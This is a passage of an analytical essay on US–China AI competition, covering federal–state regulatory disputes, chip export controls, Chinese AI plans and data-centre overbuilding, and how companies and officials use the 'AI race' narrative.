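The federal government is also in dispute with the states over who may regulate AI. Technology companies want one national rule. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, according to an industry group cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some members of Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the proposal.

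Trump then tried something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House proposed a light national standard the following March, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. None of these measures is a statute, and privacy advocates dispute that a president or an agency can cancel a state law.

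ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were still legislating on AI. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the industry had asked for a veto. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. Federal pressure evidently works in some states, although Colorado's legislators may have had their own reasons for weakening the law.

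The dispute crosses party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. His bill cleared a committee without opposition. Then the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. He told Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that he would bring the bill back.

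A federation can follow one foreign policy while its states write different consumer laws, so a dispute about deepfakes or chatbots for children would be weak evidence about the race with China. Fiefia's bill is more relevant because it applied to developers of the largest models. If a safety plan slows a company down, as the White House feared, then legislators in Utah and Connecticut, who have no responsibility for national security, have some influence over how fast the American side moves.

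Congress may settle whether states can set their own rules for AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, and some of their incoming committee chairs are already lobbying against a special panel on AI that would take work away from their committees.

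### What stays constant

All these people nevertheless say they want the United States to stay ahead of China. Trump gave that reason for postponing the executive order, Clayton for coordinating policy, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, for closing gaps in the chip controls. Even Nvidia defends its sales on national security grounds. Because people cite this goal both for selling chips and for banning them, it doesn't explain much about policy, but it does rule out some choices. An analyst who treated the United States as a single actor determined to lead would have correctly predicted that Trump would reject a slowdown and that neither party would offer China the newest chips.

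The chip controls are better evidence of a stable goal, because they cost American companies money. A Democratic administration wrote them and a Republican one kept them, although Trump disagreed with Biden on most other AI policy and revoked his main executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. Four years after the controls began in October 2022, the most advanced chips still cannot be sold to China. Trump loosened the controls slightly, and his Commerce Department later tightened them again. Even his safety policy shows some continuity, since the Congressional Research Service found that parts of his June 2026 order resemble the one he revoked.

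The events of June 12 are also hard to reconcile with the administrative-unit view of the state. A tax authority or a regulator usually gives notice, hears objections and allows time to comply. The Commerce Department took two products made by a company worth $965 billion away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. Sourbut asked how quickly a government could take control of the AI in its territory, and this case shows that it can switch a model off within a few hours.

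Making a company do something is much harder. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept a single contract clause. It had the president's support, the power to cut the company off from military business and, eventually, a favourable ruling from an appeals court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) records that Anthropic was still fighting that ruling eight months after it was designated a supply chain risk. The company had not accepted the clause. Issuing licences also did not guarantee the chip sales the government wanted, because Nvidia stopped shipping H200s that officials had approved.

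The pause in cryptography research came closest to redirecting a company's work, since it reportedly led three competitors to set aside a successful line of research. But the companies had brought the problem to the government themselves, and officials asked them to stop rather than to build something else. In these cases, officials never made a company hand over its chips or staff, or train a model it didn't want to train.

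## How the Chinese state has acted

Chinese leaders disclose little about how they reach decisions, but their government publishes long plans that set AI goals for every ministry and province. These plans are good evidence of what the leaders want. The evidence that ministries, local governments and companies work together to achieve it is more mixed.

### Three plans

The July 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, comes closest to describing a race. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and set out to build a "first-mover advantage". According to the translation in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and achieve major breakthroughs by 2025. By 2030 China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry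 worth more than 1 trillion yuan. These objectives do not include general AI. The State Council also promised both to concentrate the state's forces on big projects and to let companies choose their own technical routes, which can easily conflict.

By August 2025 the emphasis had moved from inventing AI to using it. In the AI+ Initiative, the State Council told provinces and ministries to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets a target "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The passage on models encourages several research approaches and new architectures but doesn't set general AI as a goal.

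The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which guides policy until 2030, mentions general AI in half a sentence. In the translation published by WKO, the Austrian economic chamber, the government will encourage work on agents, robotics and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The clause includes no date, budget or responsible agency. Even so, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI.

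Specialists disagree about how much to read into the plan's mention of AGI. Johanna Costigan, one of the experts in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), argues that the Chinese term refers to AI with general uses, not to human-like intelligence. The official English weakens this argument: *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial general intelligence". Her stronger argument is that the government's annual work report, which sets priorities for the year, left AGI out, so officials seem to regard it as a longer-term research topic.

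Some readers have found the plan timid on AI, and others have found it ambitious. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) describes the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". Martin Chorzempa, in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and noticed military metaphors about storming fortified positions. Both readings can be right if China's leaders mainly want to put AI to use across the economy and have only a side interest in AGI.

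### Who carries them out

Communist Party leaders can overrule any ministry. Below them, the National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and reviews large investments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and registers generative AI services. In 2017 the State Council put an office in the science ministry in charge of carrying out its national AI plan, under a committee of senior officials. By 2025 the planning commission and the industry ministry were handling the main disputes over chips and data centres.

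Central targets then pass down to provinces and cities, a process the HBS AI Institute describes as "cascading". They also spread across ministries. For example, the planning commission and the energy administration wrote instructions for applying AI+ to energy (*Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission*, translated by CSET, 2025). Private companies do most of the work, but state-linked organisations accounted for nearly a quarter of the 1,177 generative AI services that the internet regulator had registered by early 2026.

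The American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied this kind of bureaucracy in *Policy Making in China* (1988), using energy projects such as the Three Gorges dam. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. They have to bargain or appeal to someone senior to both. Scholars call this system "fragmented authoritarianism", and it resembles Allison's governmental politics model with a much stronger person at the top. Xi Jinping has concentrated power since he became party leader in 2012, so the theory may exaggerate today's divisions. It would still predict that the state acts as one on the few questions top leaders settle themselves, and bargains or drifts on the rest.

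### Idle data centres

Data centres fit the theory well. The central government encouraged local officials to build quickly, and they announced more than 500 projects, of which at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024. TechRadar relays reports from Chinese publications that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that many centres were running at 20% to 30% of capacity. Over 18 months, local governments and developers scrapped more than 100 projects, compared with 11 in 2023.

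Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, explains that local officials built data centres to meet regional targets for digitalisation, often without checking the power supply or the demand. In The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024), an employee of a chip start-up says that provinces wanted to stimulate their economies and gave little thought to how the centres would operate. A project manager quoted by Malay Mail (2025) said that investors expected the government and state-owned firms to become customers. These officials and investors were carrying out national policy in the way that benefited them most.

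In April 2024 a director at the State Information Centre, a central government research body, warned of a glut of data centres. The planning commission began a national review in early 2025, tightened scrutiny of new projects and barred local governments from pursuing small ones. The Five-Year Plan then called for "orderly" construction and for curbs on wasteful investment. Yet in July 2026 Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) reported rumours of further guidance to restrain local officials. If the rumours were right, the problem persisted more than two years after the first warning, which is evidence against treating the Chinese state as a single agent.

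The overbuilding looks less foolish now than it did in 2025, because Chinese AI companies have since run short of computing power. But they can't simply use the idle data centres, because many are in remote western provinces, where slow connections make them less useful for chatbots, and some have unsuitable chips. Schaefer thinks the new plan's main response to American export controls is to use existing hardware better, partly by pooling computing power nationally and sending work to underused centres. The centres' local owners would have to cooperate.

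### Buying Nvidia's chips while replacing them

The government wants Chinese companies to build excellent models and to stop depending on American chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent care mainly about the first aim. Huawei and Cambricon, which make Chinese AI chips, benefit from the second, because when customs officers turn away Nvidia chips, the companies that ordered them may buy from Huawei or Cambricon instead.

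In August 2025 the internet regulator and other agencies called in Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to explain their purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip, as Kumar wrote in Business Standard. The regulators worried that client data in Nvidia's paperwork might reach the US government. After Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, the planning commission and the industry ministry asked companies how many they needed, according to Tom's Hardware.

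In January 2026, Chinese officials changed their instructions on buying Nvidia's H200 chips several times. They told companies to suspend their orders, and customs officers told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country. About two weeks later, regulators told Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to prepare orders, according to *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms To Ready Nvidia H200 Orders*, a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. Chinese companies had ordered over two million of the chips by the end of the month. According to Asia Financial's *ByteDance, Alibaba Get Beijing Nod to Buy Nvidia's H200 Chips*, the three companies then had permission to buy more than 400,000, but officials were still deciding the conditions.

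Quartz (2026) reported in May that sales had frozen after Chinese buyers backed away at Beijing's direction. Some H200s arrived later in the year. Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* reports that by September the government was signalling that it might allow a newer Nvidia chip, because AI companies were struggling to run their chatbots and agents. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) adds that the industry ministry had contacted ByteDance, Alibaba and others.

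Agencies may have been undoing one another's decisions, but at least part of this pattern could also come from one careful decision-maker with two conflicting aims, self-reliance and AI growth. Such a person might pause, approve a limited quantity and then have second thoughts. RTÉ reported that officials suspended the orders so that companies would not stockpile chips before the government decided. Officials also discussed making companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, which would serve both aims. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* interprets the policy as an attempt to balance the two.

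The companies and the government disagreed, however. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites Chinese commentators who said officials saw the H200 as an American attempt to restore China's dependence on American chips, while Alibaba and ByteDance still hoped to buy it. When the government refused, the companies gave up chips they badly wanted. This shows that the government has real power over firms, but only to block what they want to do.

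The restrictions also suggest that China's leaders don't believe they are in a short race to AGI. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest, would hardly turn away the best training chips it could get. It might do so if it expected the contest to last decades and thought a secure supply of chips mattered more than a fast start. The policy also fits a government that isn't racing to AGI at all.

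### Who chose open weights?

Many leading Chinese models have open weights, and the government approves of this. In its AI+ Initiative, it promises to support open-source communities and encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to them. To observers abroad, this can look like a national plan to win over the world's developers with free models.

Charles Sun argues in the DigiChina forum that DeepSeek gave away its model's weights for commercial reasons. A company with few chips can't easily win by selling access to the most powerful model, so DeepSeek competed on efficiency. This happened to suit the government. Chorzempa points out that nothing in the Five-Year Plan prevents Alibaba or another developer from keeping its models closed. On this evidence, open weights began as a business strategy that the state then encouraged.

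Chinese officials may now want to limit foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. In July 2026 they met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss such limits and harsher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Worry about American models such as Mythos had made them keener to protect Chinese ones. Less than a year earlier, the State Council had called AI an international public good.

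Strict limits would hurt companies that use free models to attract foreign customers. They would also cut off one of the main ways people elsewhere benefit from new Chinese research. Whether the gains from Chinese AI stay in China therefore depends partly on an argument between Chinese officials and companies.

### Several races or one?

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. In his written testimony, Chan (2026) argues that they see AI as a general-purpose technology and that Chinese developers are competing in several other races.

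One race is for efficiency. Chinese laboratories rely more heavily than American ones on designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and on storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The second race is for adoption, which free models help. The third is to put AI into machines. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped to set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. In *Embodied AI*, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) attribute to Beijing the belief that true dominance in AI will come from such machines.

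Chan and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* both attribute this pattern to a combination of limited resources and official priorities. The resource limits are severe. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. If Chinese developers avoid the race to AGI mainly because they lack the resources, more chips might lead them to join it. If official priorities are the main reason, the extra chips would go into factories and services instead. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 suggests that priorities matter, but doesn't show how much.

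Chan compares only China's chip effort to the Manhattan Project. He thinks American export controls in 2022 and 2023 pushed Chinese leaders to make self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese firms supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025. Huawei coordinates many of the factories and equipment makers. This is the best example of Chinese officials and companies working towards one technological goal, and American policy helped unite them.

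Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion about AGI in The Wire China in September 2025. They found that most influential policy advisers in China did not think AGI was imminent and considered current methods a promising but probably insufficient step towards it. They saw no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. Their evidence is a little out of date because the Five-Year Plan has since mentioned general AI, but the mention is only half a sentence about exploring pathways and doesn't overturn their findings.

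Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he recommended "AI safety in parallel", which he called modest but vital. His account is consistent with a government that fears AI's dangers and still wants to compete.

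The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, argues that the Communist Party has combined the pursuit of AGI and the adoption of AI into a single state-directed project, and that it sees AGI as both attainable and necessary. Its evidence includes a speech in which Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said publicly that he wants to create AGI.

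These men run two of the country's most important laboratories and are probably sincere, but their ambitions are evidence about Alibaba and DeepSeek rather than the party. To show that the party shares them, the Jamestown Foundation would need to find officials giving AGI money, deadlines or priority for scarce chips. Officials instead limited the supply of chips to Wu's company. The foundation is more convincing when it says that adopting AI and building AGI need many of the same things. If the government pays for chips, electricity and engineers to modernise factories, a founder can use some of them to pursue superintelligence. China could therefore reach AGI without its government ever making it a national goal.

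### Money, pressure and passports

Sun concludes that the Chinese state is making it profitable for companies to follow national priorities, rather than ordering them to build specific models. Chan describes a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, with robotics among its main targets. The finance ministry has proposed treating Chinese products as 20% cheaper when government buyers compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for electricity. Sun reports that the developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's and Cambricon's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because public contracts more or less required it.

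Subsidies can also lead too many people to pursue the same thing. According to Fortune (2025), in August 2025 the government warned against disorderly competition in AI and tried to calm the investor enthusiasm that the same officials had spent years encouraging.

In 2026 the government began to use stronger methods. Meta had bought Manus, an AI company founded in China that had moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase, barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation, and limited American investment in sensitive technology firms. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times in May, describes a rule requiring certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval to travel abroad. By September some of their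 spouses and children needed approval too, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

The Chinese government had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms. Extending them to private AI staff is the clearest sign that it regards these people as national assets, and is hard to reconcile with the view that a state merely collects taxes and regulates. But the measures keep people and technology in the country without directing what anyone works on. They could also backfire, since ambitious engineers may emigrate before they become important enough to need permission.

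The authorities also treat the leading laboratories as suspects. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, relays a report that the internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot for allegedly passing users' prompts to Claude, Anthropic's model. American agencies had just accused both companies of copying American models, so if the report is right, both governments suspected them of wrongdoing in the same month.

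### An engineering state and a lawyerly society

Dan Wang, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, explained the two countries' differences more broadly in Freedom Frequency in November 2026. He calls China an engineering state, which concentrates resources on building things, and the United States a lawyerly society. Since 2020 China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, about ten times as much as the United States added. American lawyers can slow construction, but they also help entrepreneurs trust that they will keep what they create.

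Wang used to think the engineering state would do better at AI in the long run, but he has become more doubtful, mainly because the gap in computing power keeps widening. He estimates that the United States has about seven times as much as China and that Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to American ones. Washington also limits what Nvidia may sell to Chinese laboratories, and Beijing limits what they may buy. The laboratories' leaders also remember how the state turned on the businesses of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2020.

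Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in the DigiChina forum, argues that China's engineering state also relies on law, and that its regulators often help new technology by changing the law early. Driverless taxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States, partly because Chinese officials created test zones and wrote rules on liability and insurance.

Wang's description fits electricity better than AI models. Planners can count power stations and order more of them, and everyone knows what a finished one looks like. The data centres sat idle because officials applied the same habits to them, though their value depends on having the right chips and customers. Progress on models depends even more on researchers trying ideas that may fail. People who fear the government may take fewer risks, so the party may weaken companies by using its power over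 them.

### What secrecy hides

Outsiders know most of this from published plans and anonymous sources. The reports on travel limits and chip approvals cite unnamed people, and the ministries involved usually decline to comment. When a journalist writes that "Beijing" told companies to stop buying, readers often can't tell whether the order came from Xi, the planning commission or an official acting alone. No Chinese legislator has published the country's import approvals as Brian Mast published American export licences. Divisions in the Chinese government may be larger than they look, or the apparent confusion may be part of a plan that outsiders can't see.

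China's state spending on data centres and its laboratories' research are much easier to judge than its military work on AI. Reuters used procurement records to estimate that the Chinese state spent $3.4 billion on data centres in 2024. Chinese laboratories publish detailed technical papers, and American researchers recognise many of their innovations as genuine.

Published plans can't rule out a secret Chinese project to build AGI. In December 2025 Reuters revealed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine needed to make the most advanced chips. Foreign suppliers may not sell these machines to China, and outsiders learned of the prototype only after it existed. A large AGI project would be harder to hide, because it would need scarce chips and researchers whom foreign colleagues know by name. Companies would probably lose staff and computing power to it, and might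 stop publishing. There is little sign of this so far, which is decent evidence against a large project but weak evidence against a small one.

### Could the party take over the labs?

Sourbut asked how quickly, completely and coherently a government could take control of the AI in its territory. The Chinese government could probably do so within weeks, at least for the offices, staff and computers inside the country. The authorities already decide whether a founder may go abroad, sell the company or buy foreign chips. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in court for months, but a Chinese company would have little hope of stopping the party that way.

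A state takeover of Chinese AI companies might not secure all their computing power, because they rent some of it abroad, where foreign governments could cut it off. Even a fully unified Chinese programme would be small by American standards. If Wang's estimate is right and five American companies split their country's computing power equally, each would have 1.4 times as much as all of China.

The most doubtful part of a state-run AI programme is whether it would be coherent. Someone would have to decide whether the planning commission, the industry ministry or the army ran it, and persuade resentful researchers to do their best work. China's leaders seem to doubt that officials should direct research. Their latest plan gives companies more freedom to choose technical approaches and partners in state-funded projects. Ben Murphy of CSET reads this as an admission that too many Chinese discoveries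 stay in universities and state institutes instead of becoming products.

Stopping the laboratories would be simpler. A Chinese leader who agreed to pause the largest training runs could probably make Alibaba and DeepSeek obey, perhaps more reliably than an American president could bind OpenAI and Anthropic. Foreign governments would then worry less about whether he could keep the promise, which was Putnam's concern, than about whether he intended to and whether they would find out if he broke it.

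## What companies, officials and the public say about the race

Most people learn from speeches, advertisements and company statements that the United States and China are racing to build AI. Researchers have studied such texts to find out who promotes the race narrative and what its promoters want. This narrative is the public account of AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win.

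### Where the story came from

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no country was racing. Governments that believed it might cooperate less on safety, or start racing because they thought others already were. A real race would make conflict more likely and tempt developers to cut corners. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh reasoned about the consequences of race rhetoric but did not measure how common it was. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, reported that the loudest promoters of the "arms race" narrative came mostly from the technology industry and the US defence establishment.

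Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) compares the rhetoric about the race with the reality. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the strongest version of the narrative, in which China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A longer passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* adds that many of these actors stand to gain from the story, through their investments or looser rules.

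The conclusion holds only for that strong version. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects Chinese statements that also describe a contest. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in 2018 that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and a computer scientist wrote in the People's Daily that the great powers were competing for AI as a "strategic commanding height". Both men described rivalry between powers but did not mention superintelligence or a finish line.

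Governments as well as companies helped create the story of an AI race. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy literature, attributes the "cold war" framing largely to state actors and policy pundits who see AI as a matter of national security. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the start of American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China's State Council published its AI plan. Defence contractors and technology companies then took up the theme.

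The Transformer article draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, whose paper was still forthcoming when the article appeared in 2026. Its evidence includes newspaper advertisements, lobbying websites, testimony and company filings, but it gives a count of references to China for only one filing, by OpenAI. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for work at two of the organisations that the article says influenced President Biden's chip policy.

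*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. In a thematic analysis, researchers read a fixed set of texts and group what people say into recurring ideas. One was "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies promote the country's culture, values and interests. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, connected American values to lightly regulated AI by talking about small businesses. The researchers find this odd because the industry's largest companies buy up start-ups and hire away their founders. Using a fixed set of hearings stops researchers from picking only the quotations that suit them, although the senators had already chosen the witnesses.

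### One rival, many requests

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The examples that Transformer and Abiri collected, along with one from Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), suggest that people have invoked China to promote many different things.

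| Who | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Restrictions would leave America behind Chinese competitors | Lighter rules on technologies such as facial recognition |
| A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A California bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | No compulsory safety tests before release |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The Chinese Communist Party means to overtake America by 2030 | Looser copyright rules for training data, and relief from state AI laws |
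| Google, 2025 | Policy will decide a global AI competition | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2025 | Selling chips to China is "mortgaging our future" | Tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia, 2025 | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip controls |

In the last two rows, Amodei and Nvidia both appeal to the contest with China but want opposite policies. Wanting America to win doesn't settle whether to sell chips to China, because the two sides mean different things by winning. For Amodei, it means having better models than China, so every chip sold there does damage. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said it means a world that "runs on the American technology stack", in which case selling chips is part of winning. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, took a position between them at the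 same Axios event as Amodei, accepting controls on the most advanced chips but seeing an opportunity to spread American technology abroad.

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House a filing for a public consultation on the government's AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, from building data centres to putting more AI in government offices. In its own filing, Anthropic warned that authoritarian regimes were courting American AI companies, and asked the government to remove barriers to new energy supplies and to the rapid deployment of AI.

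These filings are weaker evidence of the companies' beliefs than they seem. Before asking for suggestions, the administration had announced that its aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Any competent lobbyist would have presented each request as a way of achieving that.

Transformer also repeats an older story from the New Yorker. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The story is more informative than most of the quotations because Altman was making a specific claim that officials could check, rather than a forecast.

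### Does dropping the rules help?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, focuses more on what people use the word "race" to justify than on whether it is the right word. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He grants that national security matters but argues that giving up the rules would improve it only if three assumptions were true.

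Abiri disputes three claims about the AI race. The first is that extra speed produces a lasting lead. He replies that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that rules slow developers down a lot. He cites companies that say clear rules made their work easier, and studies of environmental regulation that found small effects on competitiveness. The third is that a country that races ahead without safeguards ends up safer. Abiri thinks it would face more disinformation and cyberattacks soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control.

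Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is the weakest. A factory that has to install a filter can go on making the same product, whereas a safety test can keep a new model off the market. The effect depends on the rule, because a company that reports an incident afterwards loses much less time than one that must wait 90 days for permission. His first point is also open to dispute. A small gap suggests that a lead of a few months matters little, but people who fear China may see the same gap as proof that America can't spare those months.

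Abiri thinks the Chinese government has made a similar sacrifice. When it issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a licensing requirement that had been in the draft but kept security assessments and strict control over content. He concedes that the evidence for China is more circumstantial, because outsiders can't read the government's internal debates. If he is right about both countries, each government weakens its rules for fear of the other.

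Arbel and Tokson, who deny that AI has a finish line, add that the race narrative may bring about the race it describes. Each government sees the other's spending as a threat and spends more itself, which seems to confirm that the danger was real. They quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, who wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI not reliably doing what people intend). They also suspect that the race gives companies an excuse for neglecting safety. They think officials should weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as they do for medicines or cars.

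Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric affects Chinese debates about AI. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the group that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark at a conference can't establish that words alone cause races. Chan's account of Chinese chipmaking is stronger evidence that China reacts to American moves, since American export controls pushed Chinese leaders towards self-sufficiency, but export controls are actions rather than rhetoric.

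### What a quotation can prove

Studies of texts can show who mentions China, when they began, and which policy they link to it. They can also show when a speaker changes the argument to suit the audience. They can't show that the threat is imaginary, because people who benefit from warning of a threat are sometimes right about it.

These statements are almost as poor a guide to whether the speaker is insincere. The head of an American AI company who sincerely believed that a Chinese lead would be a disaster would write much the same filing as a cynic. A more useful test is whether speakers ever support something that would cost them money.

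By this test, Amodei does fairly well. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed the ban on Anthropic's website, although it would have removed some cheap competitors. He also called for compulsory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, including Anthropic's. But he repeated his support for chip controls and for action against distillation, both of which would hold back Anthropic's rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf does not want the industry to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

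Amodei's article is also the best defence of people who warn about China. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, then use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether Chinese officials talk about a race, since the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the army and the security ministry. China can't make enough advanced chips for itself, so Amodei argues that refusing to sell them to China prevents this outcome whatever its leaders intend.

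This answers part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. Chinese plans don't include superintelligence, which is good evidence of what the government wants now but weak evidence of what a later leader would do with a large stock of chips. Someone who thinks the harm would be irreversible could reasonably guard against a small chance of it.

However, the defence supports restricting chips, the input that Amodei thinks China most lacks, much better than it supports cancelling a state's safety law. A lead that depends on chips would survive a few weeks of testing. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may not be racing today but might feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold, a risk that the insurance argument leaves out. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, treated Amodei's later proposal for a slowdown as a scheme to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

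### Two letters in one week

In July 2026, people in the American AI industry published two open letters to their government, four days apart. The first was a response to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that nearly matched the best American models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, this letter appeared four days after a report that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models.

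Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X, and many people assumed he led it, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it. The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, and not to treat ordinary distillation as theft. They admitted that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'.

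The letter doesn't mention China, even though a Chinese model prompted it. It defines winning as getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. This definition is close to Ding's idea of diffusion, and it suits companies that sell chips, cloud services and software to anyone who uses AI. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

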